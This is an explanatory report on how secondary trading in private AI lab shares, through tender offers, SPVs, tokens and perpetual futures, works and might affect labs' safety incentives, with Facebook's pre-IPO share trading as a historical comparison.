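# How secondary markets in private AI company shares affect safety incentives

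## What are secondary markets in private AI company shares?

A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Founders, staff and investment funds hold them, and some want to sell years before the company first offers shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). The trade between these holders and their buyers is the secondary market. *SEC Focuses on Pre-IPO Secondaries Market With Two Back-to-Back Actions*, a briefing by the law firm Fox Rothschild, defines a secondary sale as one in which a holder sells existing shares to another and the company receives no money, whereas in a primary offering the company issues new shares to raise capital. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three developers of the most capable AI models, all grew as private companies, and a large trade in such shares developed during that time.

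### How a private company issues shares

A young company raises money in funding rounds, in which it creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors at an agreed price. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one such round in 2026, according to *To get into Anthropic right now, you need at least $25 million* (Garfinkle, 2026). The company's implied valuation is the price per share multiplied by its total number of shares. For example, if a company with 950 million shares sells 50 million new ones at $100 each, it receives $5 billion and its implied valuation is $100 billion. Newspapers then call it a $100 billion company, although nobody has offered to buy the whole company for that amount.

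Investors in a funding round normally receive preferred stock, which carries rights that common stock lacks. The most important is the liquidation preference, which means that if the company is sold or closes down, preferred holders get their money back before common holders get anything. If the investors above had put in $5 billion and someone later bought the company for $4 billion, they would receive all of it. Founders and staff mostly hold common stock. The difference usually disappears in a successful IPO, because preferred shares convert into common shares. Until then, common shares are riskier and tend to sell for less.

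Employers usually give staff options (a right to buy shares at a fixed price) or restricted stock units (a promise of shares) rather than shares outright. These vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments, commonly over four years. An employee who leaves early loses whatever has not vested. Vested equity may be worth millions on paper, but the employee may be unable to turn it into cash because there is no exchange on which to sell it.

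### How holders resell their shares

The owner of a listed share can sell it in seconds without asking anyone, but each trade in a private company's shares typically needs the company's approval, according to *Private Markets, Public Hype*, a guide for newcomers from the trading platform Nasdaq Private Market. Companies write these transfer restrictions into their bylaws and investor agreements. *Understanding transfer restrictions in the private market*, from another platform, Forge Global, lists reasons for them, including keeping unwanted parties out of the company, protecting confidential information and controlling when holders can cash out.

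The most common restriction is the right of first refusal. A holder who has found a buyer must first offer the shares to the company, and sometimes to its existing investors, at the price the buyer agreed to pay. A buyer can therefore spend weeks on a deal and get no shares. Other investors may also hold a tag-along (or co-sale) right, which lets them sell part of their own stake in the same deal. *Morrison & Foerster Discusses Buying Shares of Private Companies from Existing Shareholders* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), a law firm's checklist, warns that such rights can complicate or block a secondary sale. In practice, companies let most deals through. *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch* (Zheng and Wilkins, 2026), compiled for the data company PitchBook, reports that companies have used the right of first refusal on Forge at an average rate of about 18% since 2019.

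Labs prefer tender offers, in which the company lets staff or other holders sell a limited number of shares at one set price. The company decides who may sell, how much and to whom, and it often holds the tender offer alongside a funding round and uses that round's price. *2025 Annual US VC Secondary Market Watch* (Zheng, 2026) describes tender offers as becoming standard practice among leading start-ups, largely because companies that compete for AI talent need to give people a way to turn shares into cash. Twelve American start-ups announced tender offers worth about $15.9 billion in total between July 2025 and June 2026. OpenAI ($6.6 billion), Anthropic ($5.5 billion) and SpaceX ($2.6 billion) accounted for $14.7 billion of that.

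A shareholder who does not want to wait for a tender offer can go to a broker such as Rainmaker Securities or a platform such as Hiive, Forge or EquityZen, which match sellers with buyers. Gracia Group's *How to Trade Pre-IPO Companies*, a broker's guide, describes the usual steps. The seller and buyer sign a share purchase agreement, the buyer wires the cash, and the company countersigns and enters the new owner in its ledger, called the cap table. The company recognizes a buyer as a shareholder only if the buyer's name is on the cap table.

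Instead of buying shares directly, many buyers buy into a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company or partnership that a manager sets up to hold one investment and that sells interests in itself to others. The cap table lists the SPV as a single holder, without naming its investors. Zheng and Wilkins attribute the popularity of SPVs to the fact that only the first layer needs the board's approval, so interests in the vehicle can change hands, or a second SPV can buy into the first, without the company knowing. On Caplight, a data provider, single-layer SPVs overtook direct purchases by value in the first half of 2026. Most SPVs are small. According to Zheng, the median secondary SPV on the platform Sydecar in 2025 raised $930,000 from nine investors in 16 days, and charged a yearly fee of 2% plus 10% of any profit.

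These fees add up when one SPV invests through another. If $100,000 in shares doubles in value, an SPV that takes 10% of the profit leaves its investor with $190,000. Adding a second SPV with the same terms leaves $181,000, before either manager's yearly fee. These layers also make it hard to check that the shares exist. Cooley's *SEC Eyes Pre-IPO Share Sales as Private Market Retail Access Expands* (2026) describes a case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that the sellers of 11 private funds advertised direct exposure to pre-IPO companies but mainly acquired interests in other funds, which they passed on at undisclosed markups.

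Forward contracts are another way to avoid changing the cap table. The seller stays the registered owner and promises to deliver the shares later, typically once the company has listed and the transfer restrictions have lapsed. Until then, the buyer depends on the seller's honesty and solvency. Silver and Brannan (2022), in *SEC Releases Guidance Jeopardizing the Viability of Certain Pre-IPO Liquidity Products*, warned that US regulators may now treat a forward on restricted shares as a security-based swap, a kind of derivative under much stricter rules. Tokenised shares, which are blockchain tokens whose price is meant to follow a share's, are even further removed from the company's ownership records.

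The labs have opposed all these indirect routes. In July 2025, OpenAI said that any transfer without its written consent would be void. In May 2026, Anthropic named eight firms that it had not authorised to trade its stock, and for a few days SPV investors feared they had lost their money. By mid-July, Anthropic had removed seven of the eight from the list. Zheng and Wilkins think the labs' opposition will in practice affect new SPVs, because cancelling shares that existing SPVs already own would be legally arduous.

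Some shareholders cannot sell on the day a company lists. Insiders usually face a lock-up, a period after the IPO when they cannot sell, or can sell only in stages, as at SpaceX. People who own shares through an SPV wait longer, because its manager must receive the shares or the proceeds before passing them on.

### Who sells, who buys, and why the labs stayed private

The sellers are staff, former staff and early investors. Employees tend to sell to pay for something such as a home or a wedding, and fund managers sell because their fund is nearing the end of its term and must return money to its backers. Both may have waited a long time. By Zheng's count, nearly half of American "unicorns", private companies valued above $1 billion, took their first venture capital in 2016 or earlier. Former staff have the least bargaining power. In 2025 companies often used tender offers to simplify their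 cap tables, and made them choose between selling none, half or all of their shares.

The buyers include funds that specialise in secondary purchases (the largest recent one, from StepStone, closed at $3.3 billion), ordinary venture funds, family offices, wealth managers and syndicates of individuals. They usually plan to hold the shares for a few years, until the company lists. Large financial firms have also entered the market. Morgan Stanley acquired EquityZen, and Charles Schwab acquired Forge. In September 2026, brokers and fund managers told Garfinkle that a buyer needed at least $25 million for shares in Anthropic, the most sought-after lab, and might still fail to find any, while $500,000 to $1 million was enough for OpenAI.

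The labs could stay private for so long because they did not need a stock exchange to raise money. Zheng writes that SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had "appeared able to raise virtually unlimited private capital", and Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reports that investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI alone. Shareholders who want cash normally push a company to list too, but regular tender offers relieve that pressure. The secondary market therefore helps companies stay private longer, and it grows partly because they do. PitchBook's *When Access to VC Becomes a Liability* (2026) attributes the near doubling of the market from 2024 to 2025 to companies staying private longer, scarce exits and a change in founders' behaviour.

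Most start-ups have had less choice about going public. In November 2026, a PitchBook analyst said in *The cracks in venture are beginning to show* (Garfinkle, 2026) that going public was still possible for only a few companies, including SpaceX and Anthropic. In Zheng's view, even the best-funded companies moved towards going public because the infrastructure, computing power and talent they needed to stay ahead had come to cost more than private investors could comfortably supply.

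### How large the market is

Zheng and Wilkins estimate that direct secondary sales of shares in US venture-backed companies rose from an annual rate of $50.0 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $107.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. By comparison, listings and acquisitions of such companies each totaled between $119 billion and $141 billion in 2025.

These figures are uncertain. Only $29.7 billion of the latest figure comes from recorded trades, and almost two-thirds of that is tender offers. The rest of the figure comes from a model. The analysts took the 65 most actively traded unicorns, worked out who owned them, and assumed that holders from rounds more than ten years old had a 30% chance of selling, those from rounds five to ten years old 15%, and those from more recent rounds 1%. This gave a range of $90.3 billion to $123.9 billion, with a midpoint of $107.1 billion. The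 $33.6 billion width of the range is the stock that the model assigns to OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the model multiplies valuations by fixed percentages, the estimate rises whenever valuations do, even if nobody sells an extra share. The market has surely grown, but "doubled" describes its dollar value better than the amount of trading.

The evidence on concentration is firmer because it comes from actual trades. On Hiive, the five most traded companies made up 50.3% of trading value in the second quarter of 2026, and the top 20 made up 86%. On Caplight, the top five made up 42% over twelve months. AI companies accounted for 40.8% of the money that secondary SPVs raised on Sydecar in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice the share of aerospace and defence, the next largest sector. A market this concentrated shrinks when its most traded companies leave, and Zheng and Wilkins expect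 volume to "crater" as the largest companies list and their lock-ups expire.

### Where the main labs stand in December 2026

SpaceX, which had recently merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, went public first, raising $75 billion in June 2026 (Ruwitch, 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest IPO in history according to CBS News (2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Its shares sold for $83 in the IPO and closed that day at just over $97, even though the main American indexes were at a seven-month low (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

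OpenAI is now the only one of the three labs whose shares still trade solely in the private market. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Chief executive Sam Altman said in September that it would be ill-advised to list then, "given everything happening with safety". Three months earlier, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Both explanations for the delay could be true.

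### How share trading could reach safety decisions

Both OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. It can issue and list shares like any other company.

Each also has what can be called a mission guardian, a body that can overrule investors to protect the company's purpose. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its board.

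A safety incentive is what a person or a lab gains or loses by spending money or time on safety, delaying a release, or speaking up about a risk. The incentive is weak for an engineer who might forfeit unvested shares by criticising an employer, and stronger for a lab that expects to lose customers after an accident.

Trading in a lab's shares could change these incentives through four channels:

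- Prices: buyers and sellers put a running value on the lab, and that value could rise or fall with the way it handles risk.
- Employee wealth: the chance to sell turns paper holdings into cash, which could affect whether staff stay, leave or speak up.
- Control: trading changes who owns the lab and how much they have at stake, which could affect the pressure on its board and its mission guardian.
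- Competition: a valuation that a lab wants to reach or defend could affect how fast it releases models, and how fast its rivals do.

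## What does the buyer of a tokenised AI share own?

The buyer usually owns a claim on the company that issued the token, and no part of the lab. A token is an entry on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so holders can trade it at any hour without the lab's consent. It is also cheap; the crypto firm Ondo planned to offer exposure to Anthropic from $1, according to EconoTimes' *Ondo Plans Anthropic Share Token for Nasdaq’s First Trading Day* (2026). The token's value depends on what the issuer holds and has promised.

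### What stands behind a token

In the simplest arrangement, an SPV owns real shares and the token issuer owns an interest in the SPV. The lab owes the token holder nothing. It owes any dividends to the SPV, which owes them to its investors, including the issuer. The issuer owes the token holder whatever the token's terms promise. After a listing, the SPV must wait for its lock-up to end before it can sell its shares. Vested's *SpaceX Private Market Investments*, a notice to investors in a SpaceX SPV, puts the lock-up at about six months. Once the SPV sells, the token holder also depends on the issuer to pass on the proceeds.

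If the lab goes bankrupt, the SPV ranks with the other shareholders, behind all creditors, and the token probably becomes worthless. If the token issuer goes bankrupt, the shares still exist, but the holder has to prove a right to them. Carlton Fields' *Recovery by ICO Token Investors May Be Challenged*, a law firm's analysis of tokens that start-ups sold to raise money, explains that a bankruptcy court would examine what the issuer had promised, and that some holders might have no claim. A written right to redeem the token would therefore help a holder more than a general statement that the token "tracks" a company.

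Sometimes the SPV behind the token owns an interest in another SPV instead of shares. Each company in the chain then owes money only to the next one. After a listing, the proceeds pass through two managers, and the failure of either can stop the payment. The lower SPV may not own shares either. Taft's *So You Bought Anthropic Secondary Shares*, a law firm's commentary, describes an SPV that has only a contractual right to acquire shares later. If that transfer never happens, its investors may have a claim against the SPV but none against the lab.

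Holders of other tokens are owed only a sum of money that follows a quoted price. Ondo's token, for example, gives holders no Anthropic securities and no right to receive any. The issuer may buy real shares to cover what it owes. If it doesn't, another trader has to bet against the stock and pay when the price rises. *SPV-Backed Tokenization of Pre-IPO Stock*, a note from the research firm Sacra, attributes the failure of earlier designs to this arrangement, which worked only while the traders on the losing side stayed solvent. If such a trader deposits $150 as security for a token worth $100 and the share price triples, the trader owes $300 and the deposit covers only half of it.

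If the lab lists its shares, a price-tracking token becomes easier to run because it can follow a public price, but the holder still owns no shares. The token falls to almost nothing if the lab goes bankrupt, and the other side of the trade keeps the money. If the issuer goes bankrupt, the holders join its creditors.

Perpetual futures don't require shares or a token. Two traders on a crypto exchange take opposite sides of a contract on the lab's price. The "long" gains when the price rises and the "short" gains when it falls, in each case at the other's expense. Both deposit collateral, which the exchange uses to pay the winner. The deposit is often a fraction of the position, so a trader who deposits $1,000 for a $10,000 position can lose the whole deposit if the price moves 10% against them.

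An ordinary futures contract expires on a set date, and its price moves towards the asset's price as that date approaches. A perpetual future never expires, so exchanges use a funding payment instead. When the contract trades above a reference price, longs pay shorts at regular intervals, and when it trades below, shorts pay longs. Suppose a contract on a lab trades at $105, the reference price is $100, and the exchange sets the payment at 0.05% of the position every eight hours. A trader who is long $10,000 pays $5 three times a day, or about $450 a month. Some longs will sell to avoid this expense, which pushes the contract back towards $100.

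The reference price for a listed company comes from a stock exchange, but for a private lab the crypto exchange has to construct one from funding rounds, brokers' quotes or its own past trades. If it uses its own trades, the contract's reference price depends partly on the contract's earlier prices. Once the lab lists, the exchange can switch to the public price, but nobody delivers any shares. If the lab goes bankrupt, traders with short positions collect from those with long positions. Both sides may lose their collateral if the crypto exchange goes bankrupt.

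### What the layers cost

Suppose a lab's shares trade at $100. An SPV manager adds a 15% markup, which brings the price to $115, and charges a 5% fee on that, so the buyer pays $120.75. The manager will also take 20% of any profit. The buyer breaks even when the share price reaches $120.75, a rise of 20.75%. If the share price doubles to $200, the manager takes $15.85 and the buyer has $184.15, a gain of 52.5%.

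This assumes that the manager measures profit from everything the buyer paid. A manager who measures it from the original $100 takes a cut while the buyer is still losing money, which raises the break-even point to $125.94, about 26% above that $100.

With a second SPV on the same terms, the buyer pays $145.81 for the same share. The buyer breaks even only when the share price reaches $152.07, because the lower SPV takes 20% of everything above $120.75 before it pays the upper one. A lab's valuation would have to grow by about half before this buyer made a profit.

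### Robinhood's OpenAI tokens

The American brokerage Robinhood brought tokenised shares in AI labs to wide attention. At an event in Cannes in late June 2025, its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, held up a metal cylinder that he said contained the keys to the first stock tokens for OpenAI (Schwartz, 2025, *Tokenized stocks are the next big fintech buzzword*). Robinhood gave away OpenAI and SpaceX tokens to customers in the European Union as part of a larger launch of tokens for American stocks.

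A few days later, OpenAI posted that the tokens were not OpenAI equity and that it had neither partnered with Robinhood nor endorsed the offer. Tenev conceded that they were not "technically" equity, but argued that they gave ordinary investors exposure to private companies. LRT's *Lithuania’s crypto wild west is over* quotes Robinhood's explanation that its own "ownership stake in a special purpose vehicle" made the tokens possible. Tenev also described the tokens as derivatives, according to The Block's *Robinhood engages with regulators over tokenized equities* (2025). These statements are consistent, because Robinhood had an interest in an SPV and the customer had a contract with Robinhood.

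The Bank of Lithuania, Robinhood's main regulator in the EU, asked the company to explain how the tokens worked. The bank told CNBC on 7 July that it needed the answer to "assess the legality and compliance" of the tokens (PYMNTS, *EU Questions Robinhood About OpenAI and SpaceX Stock Tokens*). Robinhood's CEO, Vlad Tenev, replied in an interview that the tokens would withstand "the highest form of scrutiny" (Advisor Perspectives, *Robinhood Discussing Tokenized Equities With Regulators*, 2025).

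Schwartz reports that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, called tokenisation an innovation, while Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that it would help companies evade the SEC's rules. Her objection matters for safety because those rules require companies to disclose their risks. If people could trade a lab's shares freely through tokens, the lab would have one less reason to go public and publish such disclosures.

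### PreStocks

PreStocks, a company founded in 2025 and based in the British Virgin Islands, sells tokens for OpenAI, Anthropic and other private companies to people outside the United States, according to a Sacra profile. The tokens trade on the Solana blockchain. By May 2026, their total trading volume had passed $1 billion and more than 10,000 wallets held them, according to SolanaFloor's *PreStocks SpaceX Up 6% as Markets Prepare for Biggest IPO in History*.

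A PreStocks token costs $1 for each $1 billion of the company's implied valuation, so a price of $900 implies a valuation of $900 billion. *Jupiter's Pre-IPO Token Launch Raises Questions Over Real Ownership* reports that PreStocks would not name the holding companies behind the tokens, partly because the labs might take action against them. PreStocks describes these companies as "directly or indirectly invested" in the lab, which could mean that one SPV holds its stake through another. Buyers also pay for these layers upfront, because each token's starting price includes brokers' and managers' fees, a share of profits and a 20% buffer to support trading.

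The payments app Bleap offers the tokens to its users, adding another intermediary between them and the shares. Bleap's *PreStocks FAQs* explains that the tokens are a third party's product, are backed by an SPV, and give holders no ownership, voting rights or dividends. These users rely on Bleap, PreStocks, an unnamed holding company and possibly another SPV below it.

Holders can ask PreStocks to redeem their tokens. They must redeem a minimum amount, prove their identity, pay a fee and name the lowest price they will accept. PreStocks then freezes the tokens and makes a "commercially reasonable effort" to sell the position behind them. If it succeeds, it pays the holder in USDC, a token meant to be worth one dollar; otherwise it returns the frozen tokens. A developer at Meteora, which supplies trading funds for PreStocks, said that institutions could redeem tokens for actual shares, but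 PreStocks itself mentions only USDC.

PreStocks argues that redemption keeps token prices in line with the value of the underlying positions. If a token trades below that value, an approved trader can buy and redeem it, and if it trades above, the trader can create new tokens and sell them. This works while PreStocks can sell the underlying positions at short notice. It may be unable to do so if buyers come to doubt that those positions are valid, which is also when most holders would want to sell their tokens.

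### What the labs told buyers

OpenAI (2025) published its notice on 16 July 2025, about two weeks after the Robinhood dispute. The notice extends the written-consent rule to SPV interests, tokens and forward contracts. OpenAI warned that a breach could invalidate the underlying shares, but conceded that not every offer of exposure to its equity was a problem.

Anthropic (2026) first published its notice on 11 February 2026. Anthropic requires its board's approval for any sale of its stock or of "any interest" in it, and does not permit SPVs to acquire the stock. On 12 May (date from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets*, 2026), it added the names of eight firms to the notice, including Forge, Hiive and Sydecar. According to Quartz, Forge and Hiive replied that they handled only transfers Anthropic had approved, and Sydecar replied that it only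 did the administration for SPV managers.

Anthropic later softened the notice. In May it wrote that anyone selling its shares to the general public was probably either "engaged in fraud" or offering something that might have no value. By October it had removed the reference to fraud from that sentence. It also removed every firm except Unicorns Exchange from the list, but added that this did not mean it approved of the other firms' vehicles.

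Token prices fell steeply after the May update. The Block's *Anthropic, OpenAI tokenized PreStocks on Solana plunge after unauthorized equity transfer warnings* (2026) reports that the Anthropic token fell 38% to about $879 and the OpenAI token fell 46% to $1,080, using data from the price tracker CoinGecko. That implies earlier prices of roughly $1,420 and $2,000. The Block described both labs' notices as new that week, although OpenAI's was ten months old. If traders made the same mistake, the OpenAI token lost almost half its value because of old information. However accurate these prices were, the fall reflected doubt about whether holders would ever be paid, and had little to do with OpenAI's performance.

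The labs had practical reasons to object. OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance executives, points out that a private company with too many shareholders must start reporting to the SEC, and that SPVs make the number of shareholders harder to manage. Free trading can also raise the official valuation used to price new employees' options, leaving those employees less to gain.

### Are unauthorised transfers really void?

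Both labs use the word "void" rather than "voidable". A void contract never had any legal effect, whereas a voidable one stands until one of the parties cancels it. If the labs are right, someone who bought without the lab's consent never owned anything. There are at least three reasons to doubt that this is true in every case.

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation. Under section 202 of Delaware's corporation law, a transfer restriction adopted after shares were issued does not bind their holders unless they agreed to it or voted for it. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* raises this as a complication for the company. Whether a restriction applies could therefore differ from share to share, depending on when the company issued the share and what the holder signed. Neither lab's notice gives the date of its restrictions. The Delaware rule may not help employees much,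 since a standard equity plan includes the restriction from the start.

Derivatives are harder still for the labs to stop. A shareholder can keep the shares and sign a private contract to pay someone else whatever the shares earn. OnlyCFO quotes a standard clause that also forbids passing on "any of the economic consequences of ownership", so the shareholder may be in breach. But the cap table does not change, and Axios considers such contracts nearly impossible for a company to police. A perpetual future between two strangers involves no shareholder, so the lab has no transfer to void.

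The third difficulty comes from the Anthropic stock held by FTX, a crypto exchange that collapsed in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold about $1.3 billion of it. OnlyCFO reports that most went to SPVs, which obtained waivers of the right of first refusal and apparently had the board's approval. These SPVs probably own their shares, although Anthropic's statement that it does not permit SPVs to acquire its stock makes no exception for them. Many of the SPVs then sold interests to family offices and individuals, some of whom resold them. OnlyCFO regards these later sales as void under Anthropic's policy. That may be right, but a court would first have to decide whether an interest in an SPV counts as an interest in the stock the SPV owns.

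The labs may never ask a court to rule on these sales. OpenAI promised to enforce its restrictions "vigorously", but Axios expected Anthropic to do little, because a legal fight with small investors could have delayed its IPO. The seller may be a bigger danger to the buyer than the lab is. OnlyCFO describes a shareholder who sold exposure at a low price, sees the price multiply, and discovers that the sale was void. The shareholder can then return the original payment and keep the gain.

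### What happened to tokens at the IPO

When a company lists, it becomes clear which sellers had the shares they promised. Anthropic's 2026 listing also led to a new product, tokens meant to let customers buy at the IPO price. *Crypto platform's plan to offer tokenized shares for Anthropic IPO* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how Binance Wallet, owned by the crypto exchange Binance, took orders for these tokens at the IPO price plus a 5% fee. Customers committed $500 million within hours. Minutes after trading began on 19 November, Binance Wallet announced that it had not secured enough shares. It promised to refund everyone and divide the tokens it did have among eligible customers for free.

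A token would have cost $87.15, which is $83 plus the fee. The shares opened at $111.50, so a customer whose order had gone through would have been 28% ahead. The same thing had happened in June, when Binance Wallet had to cancel its SpaceX offer after investors asked for more than four times as many shares as were on sale. In both cases customers got their money back and lost only the chance of a gain. Ondo avoided the problem by waiting until Anthropic's shares were trading before selling its token at the market price.

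### What token holders can do about safety

Even real shareholders have limited power over a lab. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before its IPO, each ordinary Class A share carries one vote. A single Class F share, owned by a company the founders set up, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Shareholders can still vote, and Delaware law gives them some rights to inspect a company's records and to sue its directors on its behalf. A token holder has none of these rights, so someone who bought tokens to make a lab more careful would have no way to question or replace the board.

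Holders who dislike a lab's conduct can sell, but this puts very little pressure on the lab. The lab receives no money from token trades, so it loses none when they stop. After the fall in May, all the Anthropic tokens on PreStocks together were worth about $8.3 million, less than 0.001% of the company valuation implied by their price. A sell-off that small could matter only if staff or large investors took it as news about the company.

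Fraud is more likely to get management's attention, since the victims bought something with the lab's name on it and may complain to the lab or to a regulator. So far, the labs' visible response has been to warn investors. These warnings take up lawyers' and finance staff's time, and neither lab's notice is about how the lab tests or releases its models.

Token holders would mostly sue the token issuer or the SPV manager, because those companies owe them money. A lab could still become involved if a court had to decide who owned its shares. For OpenAI, which has yet to list, such a dispute could delay the IPO. That is probably the most direct way token holders could affect a lab, and it would affect safety only if the timing of the IPO did.

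## What happened when earlier companies' shares traded before they listed?

Private trading affected when Facebook listed. At the time, American law required a company with 500 shareholders to publish regular financial reports, and each sale to a new buyer could bring Facebook closer to that number. An investor used a purchase of Uber shares to change who controlled the company. WeWork's staff waited for a share sale that the buyer then cancelled. Theranos reached a high valuation with a product that did not work.

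### Facebook's share price before the IPO

Two online platforms, SecondMarket and SharesPost, began offering trades in private companies' shares in the first half of 2009, according to Fox Business' *Trading in Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn Private Shares Surging*. Fortune's *Facebook’s pre-IPO pricing history* (2012) suggests that Facebook's stock may have traded more than all other private companies' stock combined. About 79% of the sellers on SecondMarket were former employees, and about half of the buyers were asset managers or hedge funds.

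Facebook also let employees sell shares through tender offers. In 2009 the investment firm Digital Sky Technologies (DST) offered to buy up to $100 million of employees' common stock, and in March 2011 other investors offered $25 a share.

| Date | Price per share | Where the price comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $1 to $2 | SecondMarket |
| End of 2010 | $21.32 | SecondMarket |
| March 2011 | $25.00 | Tender offer for staff shares |
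| July 2011 | $34.14 | SecondMarket |
| December 2011 | $30.38 | SecondMarket |
| 31 January 2012 | $30.89 | Facebook's own estimate |
| 2 February 2012 | $40.00 | SharesPost auction |
| Spring 2012 | $42.72 | SecondMarket, last price before the IPO |
| 17 May 2012 | $38.00 | IPO price |
| 16 August 2012 | $19.87 | Nasdaq, end of the first lock-up |
| 4 September 2012 | $17.73 | Nasdaq |

Private-market prices for the same company often differed. During one month in late 2010, Facebook's valuation rose almost 25% on SharesPost and about 12% on SecondMarket. *Facebook shares pop on secondary markets* (Primack, 2012) reports that a SharesPost auction in February 2012 produced a price 29% above Facebook's own estimate from two days earlier. Facebook had taken 5% off its estimate because the shares were hard to sell, and news of its IPO filing had probably attracted buyers. Even so, the price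 of a Facebook share that week was uncertain by several dollars.

Facebook paid staff partly in shares, so it needed an official estimate of what the shares were worth. It combined three methods, one of which used recent private trades. In early 2011 it gave those trades half the weight, because there were many of them and some of the buyers had seen its financial information. That autumn it cut the weight to a quarter, because there were fewer trades and hardly any involved informed buyers.

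### The 500-holder rule

The limit of 500 shareholders dated from 1964. By Facebook's time it applied to companies with more than $10 million in assets. Sjostrom explains in *Questioning the 500 Equity Holders Trigger* that a company counted its holders on the last day of its financial year and then had 120 days to register its shares with the SEC. After that it had to report regularly, much as a listed company does.

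In January 2011, Facebook (2011) announced that it had raised $1 billion through a fund Goldman Sachs had set up for its non-US clients. DST, Goldman and Goldman's own funds had invested another $500 million the month before. Both deals valued Facebook at about $50 billion. The fund worked like an SPV and added only one name to Facebook's list of shareholders, though the deal was not a secondary sale because Facebook issued the shares itself.

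The deal looked like a way around the limit, but Facebook said it had expected to pass 500 holders during 2011 anyway. If it did, the count on 31 December would start the 120 days, so Facebook promised to begin public reporting by 30 April 2012. It filed for its IPO in early 2012 and listed on 18 May.

Facebook could have complied with the rule without listing, because a company can report to the SEC without being on a stock exchange. But a company that has to publish its accounts already bears one of the main burdens of being public, and it gets little in return if its shares still trade only in private. Facebook would surely have listed at some point, and the rule determined when it did.

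Microsoft had likewise listed in 1986 as it approached 500 shareholders, although it didn't need the money. The rule affected fewer than 3% of the companies that went public, and those tended to be successful companies that had given shares to many employees. The large AI labs would have fitted that description.

In April 2012, a few weeks before Facebook's IPO, Congress relaxed the rule in the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act. According to the SEC, a company with more than $10 million in assets must now register once it has 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not accredited investors (broadly, people and institutions wealthy or expert enough to need less legal protection). Companies also no longer had to count employees who had received their shares as pay under certain exemptions. *Patching a Hole in the JOBS Act* (2013) predicted that companies would find it much easier to avoid mandatory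 reporting.

Under this change, a lab can give shares to thousands of employees, let SPVs buy in on behalf of thousands more people, and still have fewer than 2,000 holders by the legal count. Companies with widely held shares eventually had to report publicly under the old rule, so growing companies had a reason to prepare for that scrutiny. A lab now has much more freedom to choose when outsiders first see its accounts.

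### What happened to the buyers

Existing shareholders supplied more than half of the shares offered in Facebook's IPO, 241 million of about 421 million (Facebook, 2012). At $38 each, those shareholders were due about $9.2 billion before costs, and Facebook about $6.8 billion.

Facebook's IPO price of $38 was 11% below SecondMarket's last price. On the morning the shares began trading, Fortune concluded that most private buyers had got a good deal, because the vast majority of SecondMarket's Facebook trades took place in 2011, at prices below $38. That was true only for people who could sell at once. The first lock-up ended on 16 August, and the shares closed that day at $19.87 (Kim, 2012, *Facebook Stock (FB) Closed Down As Lockup Expired*). *Facebook stock slide continues* (2012) reported that they were at $17.73 by 4 September and that the company had lost more than $50 billion in market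 value since the IPO. At that price, someone who had bought at SecondMarket's last price was down 58%, while someone who had bought for $2 in 2009 still had almost nine times the original investment.

Facebook's private share price was a poor guide to what a holder could get a few months later. These losses don't necessarily show that the private market had overvalued the company, though. The shares later rose to many times the IPO price, so the low of September 2012 may have been the bigger mistake.

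Private prices may also have influenced IPO prices. Fortune's *4 questions for the secondary markets* (2011) argued that banks competing to run an IPO would almost have to treat the private valuation as a minimum, because no bank wants to tell a chief executive that the company is worth $15 billion when private buyers are paying $20 billion. This was the writer's guess about how bankers behave, and Facebook accepted an IPO price below its last private trades. If the guess is right, a private price set by a few eager buyers can become a target that management feels obliged to reach.

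### The SEC's cases of 2012

In March 2012, after a year-long investigation, the SEC charged two fund managers and SharesPost (SEC, 2012). The managers had together raised more than $70 million to buy shares in Facebook and other technology companies.

The case against one of them, Laurence Albukerk, shows how a manager could hide a fee. He told investors in two Facebook funds that he would charge 5% when they invested and another 5% when they received their shares. But an entity his wife controlled bought the Facebook stock first, and his funds then bought interests in that entity at a higher price. He also earned a brokerage fee on the original purchase. He settled without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to give up about $210,000 and pay a $100,000 penalty.

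The SEC alleged that the other manager, Frank Mazzola, took secret commissions, made false statements about Twitter's revenue, and sold interests in a fund he knew lacked some of the Facebook shares it was supposed to own. He and his firm later agreed to pay half a million dollars, and he accepted a ban from the securities industry, according to the SEC's *Manager of Pre-IPO Investment Funds Settles Fraud Claims* (2014). SharesPost paid $80,000 and its chief executive paid $20,000 because the company had arranged trades without registering as a broker-dealer.

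Buyers of AI shares face the same problems today. The SEC's cases gave middlemen a reason to register and disclose their fees. The SEC had not accused Facebook of anything, so the cases gave it no reason to run its business differently.

### How companies took control of the trade

Xconomy's *SecondMarket Attempts to Sell Startups on the Value of Letting Employees Trade* (2011) reported that companies' worries about the platforms included "random people becoming shareholders" and employees selling so much of their stock that they no longer cared how the company did. SecondMarket responded by presenting itself as a partner that would run sales on each company's terms.

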